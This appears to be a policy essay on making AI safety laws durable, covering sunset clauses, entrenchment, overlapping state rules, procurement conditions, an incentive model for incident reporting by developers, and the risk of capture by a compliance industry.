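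A real threat of expiry gives legislators power over an agency. The Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* treats sunset review as a bargaining tool that lets a legislature influence what an agency does. An AI office that had to win renewal every few years would have to please legislators, including those whose campaigns developers help to fund. A scheduled review that leaves the law in force if nobody acts avoids most of this pressure. Under New York's RAISE Act, the state's office must report on incidents from January 2028 and may recommend changes, but the act stays in force even if legislators ignore the report.

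### Barriers to repeal

Drafters could instead make repeal harder, for example by requiring a two-thirds vote. *Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse* (Gilbert 2017) shows that such a barrier can prevent change and also keeps any change that does pass small. Suppose the tax rate is 1%, and three legislators want 2%, 10% and 20%. By majority vote, they may raise it to 10%. If the vote must be unanimous, the first legislator blocks anything much above 2%. If each legislator later wants one point more, the rate can rise from 2% to about 3%, which still leaves two of the three far from what they want. The law changes repeatedly without catching up with what most legislators want, so it is neither stable nor popular.

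Gilbert's model concerns opinions that keep moving in one direction. AI technology also moves in one direction, since the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls every year. A compute threshold protected by a supermajority rule would need frequent, large corrections but would get only small ones. The rule is a poor way to protect such a threshold, though it might suit a duty whose content doesn't go out of date.

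Most American statutes are hard to protect from repeal, because courts and scholars hold that one legislature cannot stop the next from repealing its laws by an ordinary vote. A law that voters pass directly can have more protection. In 2020 Californians approved a privacy law that the legislature can amend by majority vote, but only in ways that further the law's purpose. In effect, legislators can strengthen the law easily but need the voters' consent to weaken it.

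### Overlapping rules and access to buyers

A company gains little from the repeal of a rule if another jurisdiction imposes the same one. Cooley notes that New York copied the required contents of a safety framework from California, including the definition of catastrophic risk, and Morrison Foerster describes the two states' frameworks and transparency reports as identical. A developer would still have to write the same document for one state if the other repealed its requirement. If opponents had an independent 20% chance of winning repeal in each state, they would have only a 4% chance of winning it in both.

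The chances are not independent, because a change in the national mood would affect both states and a single act of Congress could override both. The benefit of overlap therefore depends on the terms of any federal law. Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that Congress should override state rules only with rules at least as strict, according to Quartz (2026). A company that already meets the state rules would lose little under such a law.

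A regime can also create pressure by limiting access to buyers, as the Montreal Protocol successfully did with trade restrictions. A state could buy AI only from developers that meet its safety rules. Gaikwad and colleagues point out that the federal preemption proposals they reviewed exempt state procurement, so this condition might survive even if Congress overrode the state's other rules. Losing state contracts could also cost a developer more than a fine. A company that made 0.5% of its $30 billion revenue from state contracts would have $150 million at stake, far more than SB 53's maximum fine for a violation.

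Governments have made little use of this so far. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a study that found explicit AI safeguards in only nine of 407 AI-related federal funding programmes. An executive can also rewrite purchasing conditions quickly, and a buyer may want fewer limits. Curl and Rozenshtein mention a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance.

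### One reporting duty, with features added

Suppose a state requires frontier developers to report serious safety incidents, and that the maximum fine is $3 million, as New York's is for repeat violations. The other numbers are invented, in millions of dollars. A developer has had an incident that outsiders do not know about. Reporting it would cost 20 in lost sales and extra scrutiny, so 20 is the gain from defecting. The state has a 10% chance of discovering a hidden incident. The developer reports if

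gain from complying + (chance of detection × loss if caught) ≥ gain from hiding.

If the developer gains nothing by complying, the left side is 0.3, and the developer keeps quiet. Even the $30 million fine in New York's original bill would raise the left side only to 3. The table adds one feature at a time, and the margin is the left side minus the right side.

| Feature added | Gain from hiding | Chance of detection | Loss if caught | Gain from complying | Margin |
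|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 10% | 3 | 0 | −19.7 |
| Prompt public summaries | 25 | 10% | 3 | 0 | −24.7 |
| Inspectors funded by fees | 25 | 30% | 3 | 0 | −24.1 |
| Rights for employees and customers | 25 | 50% | 33 | 0 | −8.5 |
| State contracts for compliant developers only | 25 | 50% | 63 | 0 | 6.5 |
| Shared incident database | 25 | 50% | 63 | 4 | 10.5 |
| Audit triggered by reports | 40 | 50% | 63 | 4 | −4.5 |
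| Same trigger, hidden incidents count double | 25 | 50% | 63 | 4 | 10.5 |

Hardly anyone would attack a simple duty to report, because developers could ignore it at little risk, but hardly anyone would defend it either. Publishing summaries of the reports would give journalists, researchers and insurers information they would miss if publication stopped. It would also make reporting more embarrassing for developers, giving them more reason to hide what they should report. Developers would attack the publication of summaries more than the duty to report.

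Inspectors would have a reason to defend the rule because their jobs depend on it, but developers would object to paying for inspectors. With a $3 million fine, better detection would barely affect a developer's decision to hide an incident. It becomes valuable only when the developer has more to lose, as it would if customers could claim damages for harm from a hidden incident. Protecting employees who speak up would further raise the chance of detection. Consumer lawyers and staff would then defend the rule too, but opposition would be much broader, because business groups whose members train no models would fear that the right to sue might spread to them.

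The contract condition makes honest reporting the better choice for the first time. Developers that already comply would defend the condition because it excludes rivals that don't, though a state agency that wanted to buy an excluded model would not defend it. The database lets developers that report incidents read about their rivals' incidents and fix the same faults. This access is one of Olson's selective incentives, and developers would lose it if the rule ended.

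A badly designed audit trigger could undo all this. If each report brings a costly outside audit closer, hiding an incident becomes worth another 15 to the developer, which stops reporting again. In this example, the state can solve the problem by counting a hidden incident twice when it discovers one, because with a 50% chance of discovery, hiding no longer lowers the expected count. Auditors would support the trigger, and developers close to triggering an audit would lobby to change how the state counts incidents.

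If a second state adopted the same duty, a developer would lose more if caught and gain less from repeal in either state. An expiry date would leave the table unchanged at first, but opponents could end the duty just by blocking a renewal bill before that date. Letting the agency update the definition of an incident would keep the rule relevant, and would also move much of the lobbying from the legislature to the agency.

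Whether the final rule reinforces itself depends on how the chance of detection and the gain from hiding incidents change once it is running. The rule needs a chance of detection of at least 39%, so it fails if developers learn to hide incidents faster than inspectors learn to find them. If reports become routine, as reports of near misses are in aviation, each one does less damage, so developers gain less from hiding incidents and the margin grows. If reports stay rare, customers may come to treat a clean record as proof of safety, and a first report would then do more damage each year. If the gain from hiding rose by 2 a year, all developers would comply until the margin ran out in the sixth year.

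### Easy to update, easy to weaken

An agency that can tighten a rule in a month can usually loosen it just as quickly, while a rule that can only be changed by a new statute may stay in force long after it stops making sense. The case for making a rule hard to change is therefore stronger when the rule is more likely to be right.

Suppose that a good rule is worth 1 a year and a mistaken one costs *c* a year. If the rule is easy to change, opponents remove a good one after three years, while legislators correct a mistaken one after one year. If it is hard to change, a good rule lasts ten years and a mistaken one eight. Durability then adds seven years whichever kind of rule it is. If the rule is good with probability *p*, the extra years are worth having when

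*p* > (1 − *p*)*c*.

If the harm from a bad rule equals the benefit from a good one, *p*, the probability that the rule is good, must be above 50%. If the harm is three times the benefit, *p* must be above 75%. A duty to report serious incidents may well meet the 75% threshold, but a detailed list of required safeguards probably does not, since its drafters must guess how models will work in five years. This favors making the general duty durable and the technical details easy to change.

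An agency could still make the reporting duty meaningless by defining "serious incident" so narrowly that nothing qualifies. One protection would be to make the definition easier to broaden than to narrow. The agency could broaden it immediately, but each change would expire after two years unless the legislature confirmed it. To narrow it, the agency would have to publish its evidence and wait six months. Developers would correctly say that this tilts the process against them. The justification is that they organise more easily than the public does.

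Dickinson opposes designing a regime for AI at all. He sees the same sequence of wonder, fear and legislation in each of his historical cases, which range from the printing press to elevators and comic books. In his account, early laws lock in the designs of the day and favour the large companies that help to write them. He thinks general law on fraud, negligence and contract, developed by judges one case at a time, can handle AI as it handled earlier technologies.

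His argument is strongest against detailed rules and weakest against incident reporting. Courts can compensate people only after a harm, and only if somebody knows what caused it, so incident reports would help the general law work. Judges may also be too slow, for the same reason that legislators are. Gaikwad and colleagues quote the *International AI Safety Report*, which calls this difficulty an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, and waiting for proof can leave people exposed. Reporting duties are one of the few measures that reduce the dilemma, because they produce evidence. Even a mistaken reporting rule should produce some of the information needed to see that it is mistaken.

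The democratic objection would apply even to a perfect rule. Levinson and Sachs ask why a majority that may not forbid a later one from repealing a law should be free to make repeal politically impossible. President Roosevelt meant Social Security to be beyond the reach of later politicians, and he largely succeeded without any legal barrier. In 2011 Wisconsin's Republicans sharply limited bargaining by public-sector unions, which tended to support Democrats, and exempted the unions that had endorsed the governor. Levinson and Sachs doubt there is a good reason for the law to condemn formal barriers but ignore methods like these.

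Distrust of permanent laws is as old as the United States. Gersen recounts that James Madison persuaded the first Congress to put an expiry date on a tax law, arguing that a revenue law without one went against republican principles. Alexander Hamilton defended the Constitution's two-year limit on military funding because it would force legislators to vote again in public on whether to keep an army.

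A defender of durable AI rules can reply that a later majority could still repeal them by an ordinary vote, and would only have to face the people who had come to value them. That reply works when a rule lasts because people have been persuaded of its value, as when hospitals find its warnings useful. It doesn't work when a rule lasts because its costs are too hard to see for people to debate them, and Patashnik's list of strategies includes relying more on taxes that people barely notice. Weakening opponents' ability to organise, as in Wisconsin, is worse still. Defenders of safety rules can add that a catastrophe would limit later majorities more than any statute, but almost any restriction could be excused that way, so the argument should count only where the evidence of danger is good.

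### Paperwork and safety

A compliance industry can keep a rule in force after the rule has stopped doing any good. Suppose an audit firm earns $2 million for each traditional audit, and someone invents an automated test that finds more faults for $200,000. If the law adopts the test, the firm loses 90% of its income per model, so it would have a commercial reason to defend the old audit. It would also know more about auditing than most of the legislators it lobbied. Compliance staff inside the developers might side with the firm, because their expertise is also in the old procedure.

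New York City's law on hiring software shows how a procedure can fall short of its purpose. It requires employers that use certain automated tools to have them audited for bias each year and to publish the results. Research cited by Gaikwad and colleagues found that the law established this procedure but left correcting any bias to other mechanisms. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in 2024 and found only 18 that had posted an audit. The law gave employers wide discretion to decide that it did not cover them.

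In June 2026, Anthropic proposed requiring developers to use external evaluators (Anthropic, 2026). The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that a rating and assignment system would stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator. Assignment removes the evaluator's reason to please the developer, but evaluators would still share an interest in expensive evaluations. Ratings would therefore have to depend on what evaluators find.

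A regulator could measure this by asking a developer to put 20 known flaws into a test copy of a model and counting how many the evaluators find. If spending on evaluation doubles over three years and they still find only six, the evaluation industry has grown without making models safer. The regulator could also track how often evaluations lead developers to change a model before release, and what share of serious incidents outsiders discover before the evaluators do.

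Removing a requirement can also show whether it was useful. *After the sunset* argues that a temporary law can continue to affect behaviour after it expires if compliance never depended on enforcement. If a state suspended one kind of report for a year and developers kept producing it for their own engineers, the report was probably useful. If they stopped at once and the only complaints came from the firms they had paid to write it, legislators would learn that the requirement had been serving those firms.
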